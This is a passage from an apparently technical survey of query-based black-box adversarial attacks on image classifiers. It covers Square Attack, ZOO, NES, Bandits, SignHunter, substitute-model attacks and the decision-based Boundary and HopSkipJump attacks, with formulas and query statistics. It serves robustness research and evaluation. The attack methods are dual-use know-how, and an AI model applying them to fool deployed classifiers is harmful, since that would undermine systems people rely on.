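|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 0.025 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 0.0125 | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.00625 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.0031 | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.0016 | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.0004 | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.0002 | 3 |

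For other budgets, the schedule scales in proportion, so Square Attack, like ABCAttack, strictly needs a separate run for each one. The exact schedule probably makes only a modest difference. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tried two other schedules. On ResNet-50, the average went from 78 queries to 74 with one and 92 with the other. On Inception-v3, it rose from 218 to 236 and 272, respectively. Drawing 16 squares per iteration instead of one raised the ResNet-50 average to 194. Wang's version of the original schedule has an extra halving at iteration 500, so the released code is worth checking before reimplementing the attack.

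The starting value of p also matters little. When Andriushchenko's team varied it from 0.0125 to 0.4 on ResNet-50, the attack still averaged fewer than 140 queries.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the margin loss with the cross-entropy on the target class, which takes every class into account. The margin compares the target class only with the highest-scoring other class, which keeps changing among ImageNet's thousand classes. They suspect that changes made against one class then cancel those made against another. With the cross-entropy loss, the attack produced the target label for all 1,000 images tested on Inception-v3, with an average of 4,584 queries.

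Under an L2 bound, a larger change in one part of the image leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The L2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two squares, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed L2 norm to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

### Why squares save queries

Giving a whole square the same sign helps to the extent that neighbouring slopes agree, as with GenAttack's coarse grid. If every slope in one colour channel of a 50-by-50-pixel square were equal, a shared sign would shift the score about 50 times as far as independent signs typically would.

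The reason for using squares is how convolutional networks process images. At every position in the picture, a convolutional filter computes an output from a small patch of pixels, such as 3 by 3. If the attacker doesn't know the filter's weights, altering every pixel in a patch allows the largest possible change in the output. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, among shapes of a given area, a square contains the greatest number of complete patches.

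A 50-by-50 square contains 48 × 48 = 2,304 patches of 3 by 3 pixels. A 25-by-100 rectangle has the same area and contains 2,254, while 2,500 scattered pixels would almost never fill even one. The argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer squares to scattered pixels, but only a weak reason to prefer them to rectangles. It also applies only to the largest possible change. A filter whose positive and negative weights cancel doesn't respond to a uniform change, except at the edges of the square.

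Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each part of the design on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Every version of the attack fooled the network on all the images.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | independent | random noise | 393 | 132 |
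| Scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

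Squares and shared signs work best together. Sharing signs reduces the average number of queries from 401 to 339 when the changed pixels are scattered, and from 153 to 73 when they form squares. The stripes mainly help with easy pictures, cutting the median from 26 to 11 queries but the average only from 91 to 73. On VGG-16, the median is one query, so the stripes alone fool that network on at least half of the pictures.

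The rectangle row does not fully isolate the effect of shape, because the rectangles also vary in area. Their two side lengths are random, and only their average area matches the square's. By the stated formula, about half of them cover less than 40% of the square's area. These small rectangles may account for some of the gap between 93 and 73 queries.

The results are stable. Over ten runs with different seeds, the average on ResNet-50 was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2. Wang's own runs averaged 217 queries on Inception-v3, 78 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, close to the original 197, 73 and 31.

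ABCAttack has none of these features. Its ten starting pictures have independent noise with a root-mean-square size of 0.014 at this bound, compared with 0.05 at a corner. If the network responds linearly, a random corner shifts a logit about 3.5 times as far as this noise does. Mixing the pictures leaves neighbouring values almost unrelated. The closest version in the table, which has scattered pixels, independent signs and a noisy start, averages 393 queries. But it still uses corners and a single candidate, so we can't use it to tell how many of the 2,759 queries ABCAttack averaged on Inception-v3 are due to the bee colony.

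Working at the corners makes perturbations easier to see. On a 224-by-224-pixel picture, moving every value by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 19.4, while SimBA's untargeted perturbations averaged 3 to 4. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that Square Attack succeeded on all 100 pictures from each of three datasets, but with much larger perturbations than the paper's own method. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that perturbations at a bound of 0.05 are visible, both for their own attack and for the others they tested. Cao's team claimed that people can't see ABCAttack's perturbations at the same bound.

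Tightening the bound to 4/255, which Andriushchenko and colleagues consider imperceptible, raises Square Attack's average on ResNet-50 from 73 queries to 652. On Inception-v3, the average is 1,013 queries and 5.4% of attacks fail. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes Square Attack as needing only a few dozen queries, which is true of some networks at the looser bound.

### What the convergence theorem covers

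Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a random search of this kind approaches a point where the loss is flat. Let g be the loss, x_t the picture after t steps, and γ/√T the step size for a run of T steps. E denotes an average over the random draws. The theorem states that

min over t of E‖∇g(x_t)‖ ≤ 2/(γ × c × √T) × (g(x_0) − E g(x_{T+1}) + γ²CM/2)

M limits how quickly the gradient can change between images, and C limits the length of the random updates. The constant c sets a minimum for the average overlap between the updates and any possible gradient direction. Running the search four times as long halves the first factor and so roughly halves the bound on the gradient.

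A point where the loss is flat need not be misclassified, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an adversarial example. It also leaves out the box constraint, although the attack clips the image at every step. It assumes a smooth loss, which excludes the many networks built from ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. It also requires steps that keep shrinking as T grows, but the attack's smallest square, a single pixel changed by twice the bound, has a fixed size.

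The main gap is that Square Attack doesn't meet the condition on c. Suppose the slopes alternate between +1 and −1 like the colours of a checkerboard. A square with an even side and one sign per channel covers as many positive slopes as negative ones, so its total effect is zero. (In the published formula for this pattern, the exponent kl is a misprint for k + l.) The proof covers a variant that draws a separate sign for every value and lets squares wrap around the image's edges. In the ablation, squares with separate signs took 153 queries on average, about twice as many as the final design.

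The checkerboard shows that the proof fails for Square Attack, but the attack wouldn't necessarily get stuck there. After clipping, a square changes only the values that weren't already on the chosen side, and such an uneven change can overlap with a checkerboard.

### Later variants

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, which are compact regions of similar colour. The attack starts with every value of the perturbation at +ε, flips the sign of one region in one colour channel at a time, and keeps the flip unless the loss gets worse. After trying every region, it divides the picture into about four times as many regions. On 19 ImageNet networks, with a bound of 4/255 and 1,000 iterations, its success rate averaged 2.1 percentage points higher than that of the best of four older attacks. The paper's success rates include pictures the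 network already got wrong, so they aren't comparable with the others given here.

On the one ordinarily trained network in that test, a ResNet-50, the rate was 87.3% for Superpixel Attack, 84.6% for Square Attack and 72.0% for the parsimonious attack. On the other 18 networks, nearly all trained to resist attacks, Square Attack and the parsimonious attack differed by less than one percentage point. The advantage of placing squares freely may therefore depend on the kind of network.

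Other researchers have adapted the method to different perturbations and search strategies. Patch-RS, which Gupta and colleagues compare with STROKE, uses random search to optimise a single visible patch. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) applies a population method to the positions and side lengths of squares.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* introduces RIBA, an attack that learns where to search. It stores an average and a spread for each value of the perturbation and draws new perturbations from them. After every query, it trains a small network on all the answers so far to predict a perturbation's score, then shifts the averages towards perturbations with high predicted scores. On Inception-v3 at a bound of 0.05, RIBA used a median of 66 queries, compared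 with 31 for Square Attack, but on the hardest 5% of images it averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer processes an image in patches rather than sliding a filter over every position. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each patch as a whole into a list of numbers. A square 50 pixels wide covers between four and nine complete patches. From iteration 1,000 onwards, the squares are too small to cover a complete patch, so the argument based on complete patches no longer applies.

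*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found that query attacks on vision transformers needed more queries and succeeded less often than attacks on convolutional networks. *BlackboxBench* found both ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional, so the lack of convolutions can't fully explain the difference.

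The RIBA experiments give figures for Square Attack itself, at a bound of 0.05 and with 1,000 pictures per network.

| Attack | Inception-v3: success, average, median | ViT-B/16: success, average, median |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 |
| Square Attack | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.9%, 204, 102 |
| RIBA | 99.2%, 239, 66 | 100%, 311, 79 |

Square Attack's median is three times as high on the transformer, but its average is slightly lower. The RIBA paper attributes the higher median to the stripes, which Andriushchenko's team chose because convolutional networks are sensitive to them. This explanation fits the ablation on ResNet-50, where the stripes improved the median more than the average. The squares evidently still work on ViT-B/16, even though the theory behind them concerns convolutions. Superpixel Attack's gains on transformers, 1.5 to 2.2 points, also overlap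 with its gains on convolutional networks. Running Square Attack on ViT-B/16 from random noise would show whether the stripes cause the higher median, but the RIBA paper doesn't include that test.

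## Estimating the gradient from queries

Random search ignores how much a change lowers the margin. Square Attack, for example, keeps a square whether it lowers the margin by 0.3 or by 0.003. An attack that estimates the gradient uses the size of the change to work out how to move every value in the image at once. This is difficult because it has to estimate many slopes, one for each value.

### Finite differences

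The direct way to measure a slope is to nudge one input value up and down by a small step h, submit both pictures, and divide the difference in loss by the distance between them:

slope_i ≈ [L(x + h × e_i) − L(x − h × e_i)] / (2h)

Here e_i is a change of 1 in value i and 0 everywhere else. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 values, so estimating the full gradient takes 536,406 queries. A one-sided version compares each changed picture with the original and takes 268,204 queries, but it is less accurate. Suppose the loss changes by 0.5t + 4t² + 10t³ when a value changes by t, so the true slope is 0.5. With h = 0.01, the one-sided estimate is 0.541 and the two-sided estimate is 0.501. The two-sided estimate is closer because the 4t² term is the same on both sides and cancels.

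A smaller h makes both estimates more accurate until rounding error outweighs the gain. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in ZOO. If the slope is also 0.0001, the two scores differ by 0.00000002. Neither 32-bit arithmetic nor a service that reports four decimals can resolve that difference in a score of 2.5. 8-bit image files impose a stricter limit. Their levels are 0.0039 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, so a step of 0.0001 disappears when the attacker saves the picture. Attacks with very small steps therefore work only on classifiers that accept fractional pixel values, as most do when an evaluator calls the model directly.

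### Why the true gradient is cheap

Someone who has the network's weights needs far less computation to get the gradient. In *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, Nesterov (2011) recalls a result from the early 1980s. If a program computes a function through an explicit sequence of differentiable operations, another program can compute all the function's partial derivatives with at most four times as much computation. For Inception-v3, that is equivalent to at most four forward passes, compared with 536,406 when estimating the gradient from queries.

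Back propagation computes the gradient by working from the output towards the input. For each intermediate number, it finds how fast the loss changes with that number, using the slopes already found for the numbers computed from it. Each multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for each factor. The work is therefore proportional to the number of operations in the network, whereas finite differences repeat the whole forward pass for each input value. A larger image slows both passes by the same factor.

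The backward pass needs the stored result of every intermediate step. An attacker who only sends queries never sees those results.

### ZOO: a few values at a time

Chen and colleagues' answer to the cost was to move before the gradient is complete. In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, updates those values and goes on to another 128. It minimises

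‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(margin, 0)

where the margin is the difference of log-probabilities and c sets how much misclassification matters compared with a small perturbation. Once the label is wrong, the second term is zero and only the size of the perturbation remains to be reduced.

The updates follow Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks. For each value, it keeps a running average M_i of the measured slopes g_i and a running average v_i of their squares:

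M_i ← 0.9 × M_i + 0.1 × g_i

v_i ← 0.999 × v_i + 0.001 × g_i²

After correcting both averages for having started at zero, it moves the value by −η × M_i / √v_i, where η is the step size. On the first visit to a value, the ratio is simply +1 or −1, so only the sign of the slope counts. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides each slope by an estimate of the curvature. One extra query, for the unaltered picture, gives the curvature for all the values:

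curvature_i ≈ [L(x + h × e_i) − 2L(x) + L(x − h × e_i)] / h²

Adam was usually faster and produced smaller perturbations. Rounding error may partly explain this, since with h = 0.0001 the formula divides by h², or 10⁻⁸.

On ImageNet, ZOO searches a coarse grid like GenAttack does, but its grid is smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels. This grid has 3,072 values, so estimating a complete gradient takes 6,144 queries. In a run of 1,500 iterations, ZOO updates each value about 62 times on average. At full resolution, the same number of iterations would not be enough to update every value even once.

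A 32-by-32 grid is too coarse to fool the network on every picture, and a hard targeted attack can take millions of queries. Chen and colleagues tested one such case, a photograph of a bagel on which the 32-by-32 attack had failed. They tried to make the network label it "grand piano", which initially had a probability of 0.0006%. They refined the grid to 64 by 64 after 2,000 iterations and to 128 by 128 after 10,000, and they sampled more often from regions where the values had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement, it still hadn't succeeded after 20,000 iterations. Without the preferential sampling, it needed another 557,000 queries.

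For MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO also searches for a good value of c by running the attack up to nine times. On CIFAR-10 that allows up to 9 × 1,000 × 256 ≈ 2.3 million queries, which probably explains the 2.1 million that Alzantot's team counted.

### Natural evolution strategies: random directions in opposite pairs

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the values together. Their attack uses natural evolution strategies (NES), which draw a random direction u_i by giving each pixel value its own normally distributed number. The attack submits the picture shifted a little way along u_i and a little way in the opposite direction. After n such pairs, it estimates the gradient of the target class's probability P as

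estimated gradient = 1/(2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] × u_i

where σ is the size of the shift. A direction that raises the probability enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that lowers it enters with a negative weight. Strictly, the formula estimates the gradient of a blurred P, averaged over a small cloud of noise around the picture.

The opposite pairs remove a large source of error. If P is 0.9 and a shift changes it by 0.001, weighting u_i by P(x + σu_i) alone gives it a weight of 0.901 or 0.899, almost none of which depends on the direction. Subtracting the opposite picture's score leaves only the part that depends on u_i.

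The attack makes 50 queries for each gradient estimate, takes a step of 0.01 along the estimate's sign, clips the image to the bound and repeats. The 50 queries are probably 25 pairs. The printed algorithm could also mean 50 pairs, or 100 queries per estimate, but the reported median of 11,550 queries is an odd multiple of 50, which suggests 25. The attack's σ of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level in an 8-bit file, so saving the first set of shifted images in that format would round away about 95% of the changes.

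An estimate from 25 pairs of queries is very rough. With m random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(m/d), or 0.01 for Inception-v3 with m = 25. If all components of the true gradient had the same magnitude, the estimate would have the right sign for 50.4% of them.

An attack can work even when many of the gradient signs it uses are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the signs correctly and the rest by chance, so that about 60% were right. After a single step with these signs, at a bound of 0.05, the network misclassified more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. That figure seems to include the images it misclassified before the attack, perhaps a fifth of the 1,000. One NES estimate gets far fewer than 60% of the signs right, so the attack compensates by taking hundreds of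 steps and using momentum, which averages successive estimates.

NES, which uses a rough gradient estimate, made Inception-v3 assign the chosen label to 99.2% of 1,000 images within a million queries per image. Its median of 11,550 queries is close to the 11,081 that GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, later needed on the same network at the same perturbation bound.

### Bandits: what the attacker already knows about the gradient

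*Prior Convictions* examines whether a better formula could get a more accurate gradient from the same queries. It treats the problem as k equations, one for each measured direction, with d unknowns. The standard solution, least squares, picks the shortest gradient that fits all the measurements, and is the best available estimate if the attacker knows nothing else about the gradient. NES gives nearly the same answer because random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of 0.002, so each one measures a separate part of the gradient and least squares has little overlap to correct. The paper's bound on the difference between the two estimates is too loose to establish that they are close for 50 directions on Inception-v3.

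The attacker also has some prior knowledge of the gradient. Ilyas and his co-authors followed NES attacks on 1,000 images and found that the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so each gradient is a good first guess at the next. They also found that gradient values at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and that averaging the gradient over square tiles left its direction much the same.

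Their attack, Bandits, takes its name from bandit optimisation, the theory of repeated choices in which each round reveals only the loss of the choice made. The attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient. In each round, it draws a random direction u and compares two slightly different guesses, v + δu and v − δu, by moving the picture a short distance s along each:

Δ = [L(x + s(v + δu)) − L(x + s(v − δu))] / (δs) × u

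It then shifts v towards Δ and moves the picture one step against v. A round takes two queries, compared with 50 for each NES step, because v carries over from one round to the next. (The printed pseudocode has a sign error. Followed literally, it turns v away from the gradient.)

For an L-infinity bound, every entry of v has to stay between −1 and 1. The attack converts an entry into a probability p = (v + 1)/2 and updates that:

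p ← p × exp(ηΔ) / [p × exp(ηΔ) + (1 − p) × exp(−ηΔ)]

For an entry of 0.2, p is 0.6. If ηΔ is 0.1, the update raises p to 0.647 and the entry to 0.29. The same value of ηΔ raises an entry of 0.90 only to 0.92, so the guess strengthens without leaving its range. To use the similarity between neighbouring pixels, the attack stores one entry per tile and colour, and enlarges v to full size whenever it needs an image.

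Both kinds of prior knowledge help. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of 10,000 pictures. Carrying v over from step to step cut the failure rate to 11.6%, and adding tiles cut it to 4.6%. On the pictures that NES solved, the average fell from 1,735 queries to 1,214 and then to 703. The gain from carrying v over doesn't show when each method is averaged over all of its own successes, because Bandits without tiles then averages 1,781 queries, slightly more than NES.

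Under an L2 bound, the average number of queries for the images NES attacked successfully fell from 2,938 to 999. The paper's text calls this a fivefold reduction, but its table shows a threefold one.

### SignHunter: signs only

Under an L-infinity bound, the attacker uses only the sign of each slope. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) therefore estimate only the signs. Their attack, SignHunter, starts with a guess, such as a plus for every value, and moves each value by the full bound in the direction of its sign. It then tries flipping all the signs, then the first half of the list, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on. It keeps a flip unless the loss gets worse.

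Suppose a picture has four values, and raising each by the full bound changes the loss by −3, −1, +2 and +1, respectively. Lowering a value has the opposite effect.

| Signs submitted | Total change in loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | −1 | starting guess |
| − − − − | +1 | flip undone |
| − − + + | +7 | flip undone |
| + + − − | −7 | flip kept |

The attack finds the best combination in four queries because neighbouring values have the same best sign. If the effects were −3, +1, −2 and +1, flipping either half would not help, and the attack would need all eight queries, ending with flips of each single value.

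When n is a power of two, SignHunter's complete sweep of n values takes 2n − 1 queries after the first. Otherwise, n is rounded up to the next power of two. Inception-v3 has 268,203 input values, slightly more than 2^18, so its sweep takes about a million queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that a complete sweep does at least as well as the single-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their proof assumes that the probing step is small enough to measure slopes accurately, but SignHunter uses the full perturbation bound as its step.

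On ImageNet, SignHunter never gets near a complete sweep. It fooled Inception-v3 on 98% of pictures within 10,000 queries at a bound of 0.05, averaging 579 queries. By query 579, it flips the signs of 524 values at a time, a little over half a row of pixels if the program stores the picture row by row. In that case, it searches the corners of the permitted box by flipping thin horizontal strips, much as the parsimonious attack does with square blocks.

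Whether SignHunter estimates the gradient is debatable. Its formula divides the change in loss by the step size, but the step size is constant and the method only checks which result is larger. Javeri and colleagues group it with Square Attack among the search methods, which seems right. SignHunter's success supports searching the corners more than it supports improving gradient estimates.

Under an L2 bound, the method loses its advantage. It has to spread the perturbation evenly, so on Inception-v3 a bound of 5 lets it change each input value by only 0.0097. It failed on 23% of images there, compared with 11% for Bandits.

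Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tuned the rival attacks on an artificial loss function instead of on real classifiers, so their comparisons call for some caution. With those settings, Bandits failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images at an L-infinity bound of 12/255, though it succeeded on 93% of ImageNet images at a similar bound. The high failure rate on the smaller CIFAR-10 images suggests that the settings were poor.

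### How the number of queries grows with dimension

The theory of optimisation without gradients is usually called "zeroth-order optimisation". A standard reference is *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017), the journal version of Nesterov's 2011 paper. The 2011 version shows that methods using random directions usually need at most about n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient descent, where n is the number of variables.

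The factor n comes from sideways movement. If g is the true gradient and u a random direction, the estimate (g·u)u equals g on average. Its squared length, however, averages up to n + 4 times that of g, and nearly all of the excess points in directions that don't help. To keep it from swamping the useful part, the method has to take steps about n times shorter. After N steps on a smooth convex function, the average remaining error is then at most about

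4(n + 4) × L1 × R² / (N + 1)

where L1 limits how quickly the gradient can change and R is the distance from the start to the best point. A further term depends on the probing step and vanishes as that step shrinks.

In the worst case, random directions save no queries. For Inception-v3, it would take 268,203 short steps at two queries each to match one gradient step. The total, 536,406 queries, is the same as for measuring every slope separately. Nesterov's experiment on a chain-shaped quadratic function came close to this case. The random method needed 31,055 blocks of n iterations to reach the accuracy that gradient descent reached in 7,654 iterations. The additional factor of about four matches the conservative step size in the formula.

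In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) put the penalty at √d, where d is the number of variables. The penalty applies to the error after k iterations, which is proportional to √d/√k. To keep the error constant as d grows, k has to grow in proportion to d, which agrees with Nesterov's factor. They also prove that no method based on such function values can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and sometimes logarithmic factors.

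Their setting allows random noise in the function values as long as both values in a pair contain the same noise, so that it cancels in the difference. A classifier that adds new noise to every answer does not meet this condition.

These results assume a convex function, which has no local optima to get stuck in, and a bounded search region or a known distance to the optimum. A classifier's loss isn't convex, and for non-convex functions Nesterov proves only that the method approaches a point where the function is flat. The number of queries this takes grows with n, the number of input dimensions, if the function is smooth and with about n³ if it is not. Javeri and colleagues rely on a bound with the same n³ term in their 2026 analysis of gradient-estimation attacks. For Inception-v3, n³ is about 2 × 10^16, but the Bandits attack averages 1,117 queries on that network, so a bound of this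 kind can't predict how many queries an attack will need.

Attackers do so much better partly because they can use any misclassified picture within the bound, and they don't need the whole gradient to find one. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly set the signs of the largest 30% of slopes correctly and the others at random, a single step caused the classifier to mislabel about 70% of pictures. Finding every sign would take far more queries, at least n/log2(n + 1) (about 14,900 for Inception-v3), even if each answer gave the exact number of correct signs.

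The effective number of dimensions is also much smaller than the number of pixel values. The version of Bandits that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran used tiles to search a space with about 36 times fewer dimensions than the full image. The worst-case theorems have to allow for slopes that are unrelated between neighboring pixels and gradients that change completely between steps, neither of which photographs and trained networks produce.

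### Borrowing a gradient from a substitute model

A substitute model offers more detailed prior knowledge, since the attacker can compute its exact gradient without querying the target. This gradient can be useful even if it doesn't closely match the target's. On Inception-v3, a substitute gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the target's is as informative as about 2,700 random directions, which would require 5,400 queries. The attacker still has to determine how far to trust the substitute's gradient.

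PRGF, short for prior-guided random gradient-free, mixes the substitute's gradient into every direction it tests:

u = √λ × v + √(1 − λ) × w

Here v is the substitute's gradient scaled to length one, and w is a random direction perpendicular to it. The attack relies almost entirely on the substitute when λ is close to 1, and on random directions when λ is close to 0. PRGF sets λ by using a few queries to estimate the cosine between the two models' gradients, so a misleading substitute wastes some queries but doesn't ruin the attack.

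The subspace attack uses an update like that of Bandits and takes its test directions from the gradients of several substitute models. With three substitutes, for example, it explores three basic directions instead of hundreds of thousands. The attack makes no progress if the target's gradient has almost no component along any of these directions, so it switches off random parts of the substitutes to vary their gradients.

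BASES searches over weights for a group of substitute models instead of estimating the target's gradient. It runs a white-box attack on the weighted group and submits the resulting picture to the target. Then it changes one weight at a time and keeps the change if the target's score improves. The search has only as many dimensions as there are substitutes, so a few queries can cover it. However, every picture it tries fools some mixture of the substitutes, so the attack may fail against a target with very different weaknesses.

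CG-Attack and MCG learn from many attacks on substitute models before querying the target. CG-Attack learns a distribution of likely perturbations for a given image, transfers part of it to the target, and adjusts the rest using the target's responses. MCG trains a perturbation generator across several substitute models so that it can adapt to a new model after a few queries. *BlackboxBench*, which covers methods published up to 2023, found that MCG was the strongest score-based attack and that attacks with a substitute generally need fewer queries and smaller perturbations.

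*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested MCG under harder conditions, allowing 100 queries per picture on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The table gives success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack. AdvFlow, included for contrast, applies NES to a pretrained image generator and uses no substitute classifier.

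| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 82.6%, 4.2 | 49.4%, 30.0 | 23.8%, 30.8 | 26.6%, 35.2 |
| CG-Attack | 44.0%, 18.1 | 22.2%, 16.1 | 19.5%, 26.1 | 16.3%, 35.3 |
| AdvFlow | 18.6%, 18.3 | 5.8%, 32.3 | 4.1%, 24.0 | 5.9%, 27.5 |

MCG averaged 4.2 queries on ResNet-50, which means that the generator's first few guesses usually worked, with hardly any search. On Swin, a transformer, it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the pictures and averaged 31 queries when it did. AdvFlow's success rate falls even more steeply between the two networks, so Swin is probably harder to attack regardless of the substitutes used. MCG's substitutes also resemble ResNet-50 more than Swin, and the effect of this mismatch is clearer in the query counts, which rise sevenfold for MCG and by less than a third for AdvFlow.

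Song and colleagues' own attack doesn't need a substitute model and had the highest success rate on every network they tested. But it uses an image editor to change the background, weather or materials in a picture, so its results don't measure robustness to small perturbations.

These query counts don't include the work of getting the substitute. Chen and colleagues took six to eight minutes to train the small substitutes that produced the results in the ABCAttack paper's "C&W" row. The substitutes had the same architecture as the target, an advantage a real attacker may not have. Chen and colleagues considered the approach impractical for ImageNet, where the substitute would have to be a large network trained on many labelled pictures.

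Attackers can avoid that expense by downloading networks already trained on ImageNet, which requires no queries to the target. This works when the target sorts pictures into the same or similar classes. For a specialised classifier, such as one that grades medical scans, the attacker may have to collect pictures and pay for queries to the target to label them. MCG also requires training its generator once. An evaluator who reports an average of four queries should name the substitutes and the data used to train them, because the same attack may need many more queries when the substitutes are less similar to the target.

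## When the system returns only a label or a few scores

ABCAttack needs the probability of the true class, and many services don't return it. An attacker who sees only the label can assign a score of 1 while the label is right and 0 once it is wrong. But a small change to a correctly classified picture nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so all ten candidates would score 1. ABCAttack would then move at random, as it does whenever all scores tie. Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the score, so it would never get past its starting stripes. An attack based on natural evolution strategies would subtract identical scores and estimate a gradient of zero. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's usual loss in this setting as a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, the surface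 in the space of pictures where the label changes.

### Starting from a misclassified picture

Near the boundary, small changes do alter the label. Decision-based attacks therefore start on the far side of it, with a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, and solve the problem that *BlackboxBench* writes as

minimise D(x, x′), subject to x′ being misclassified,

where D is the distance between the original picture x and the altered one x′. A score-based attack stays within the bound and looks for a wrong label. A decision-based attack has a wrong label from the outset and tries to get within the bound. To turn its result into a success rate, an evaluator counts the pictures whose distance is ε or less when the budget runs out.

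The starting picture can look like anything. For an untargeted attack, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) draws every pixel at random, and draws again if the classifier returns the original label. For a targeted attack, it starts from any picture that the classifier puts in the target class.

The Boundary Attack then walks along the boundary between right and wrong labels. It takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. It keeps the new picture if the label is still wrong. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of them should still give a wrong label, so the attack shortens them when fewer do and lengthens them when more do. It also adjusts the size of the step towards the original, and stops when that size is close to zero.

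On ResNet-50 this took an average of 1.2 million queries. The final perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 0.0003, or 0.08 of a level in an 8-bit file, so saving the picture in that format would erase most of the change. An attacker who only wants the change to be hard to see can stop much sooner. In one targeted example, Brendel and his co-authors started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries the picture looked like a cat with no trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

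### HopSkipJump: find the boundary, then its direction

The Boundary Attack makes no use of the steps it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses rejected steps as well as accepted ones to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round of the attack finds the boundary by binary search, estimates its direction, and steps away from it into the misclassified region.

As an example of the binary search, suppose the misclassified picture lies at an L2 distance of 40 from the original. The attack blends the two, and the label is wrong whenever the misclassified picture's share of the blend is 0.30 or more. The attacker doesn't know this threshold, only that the label is right at a share of 0 and wrong at a share of 1.

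| Query | Share submitted | Label | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | right | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | right | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.296875 | right | 0.296875 and 0.3125 |

After six queries the attack can return the blend at 0.3125, which is misclassified and has a distance of 12.5, compared with 12.0 at the boundary. Four more queries narrow the search interval to less than 0.001. HopSkipJump uses a much smaller tolerance, which depends on the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 picture under the L2 norm, it makes 26 queries per search. If the line between the two pictures crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

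At the boundary, the attack submits B copies of the picture, each shifted slightly in a random direction u_b, and computes

estimated direction = (1/B) × Σ s_b × u_b

where s_b is +1 if the copy is misclassified and −1 if it isn't. The sum points into the misclassified region. The binary search stops slightly inside that region, so more than half of the copies tend to come back wrong. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright correct for this by subtracting the average of the s_b from each one. Far from the boundary every s_b would be the same and the estimate would be worthless, which is why each round needs the search.

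The attack then takes a long step in the estimated direction, halving the step until the new picture is misclassified, and searches for the boundary again between that picture and the original. The first round uses 100 random copies and round t uses 100 × √t, so a budget of 10,000 queries allows about 26 rounds.

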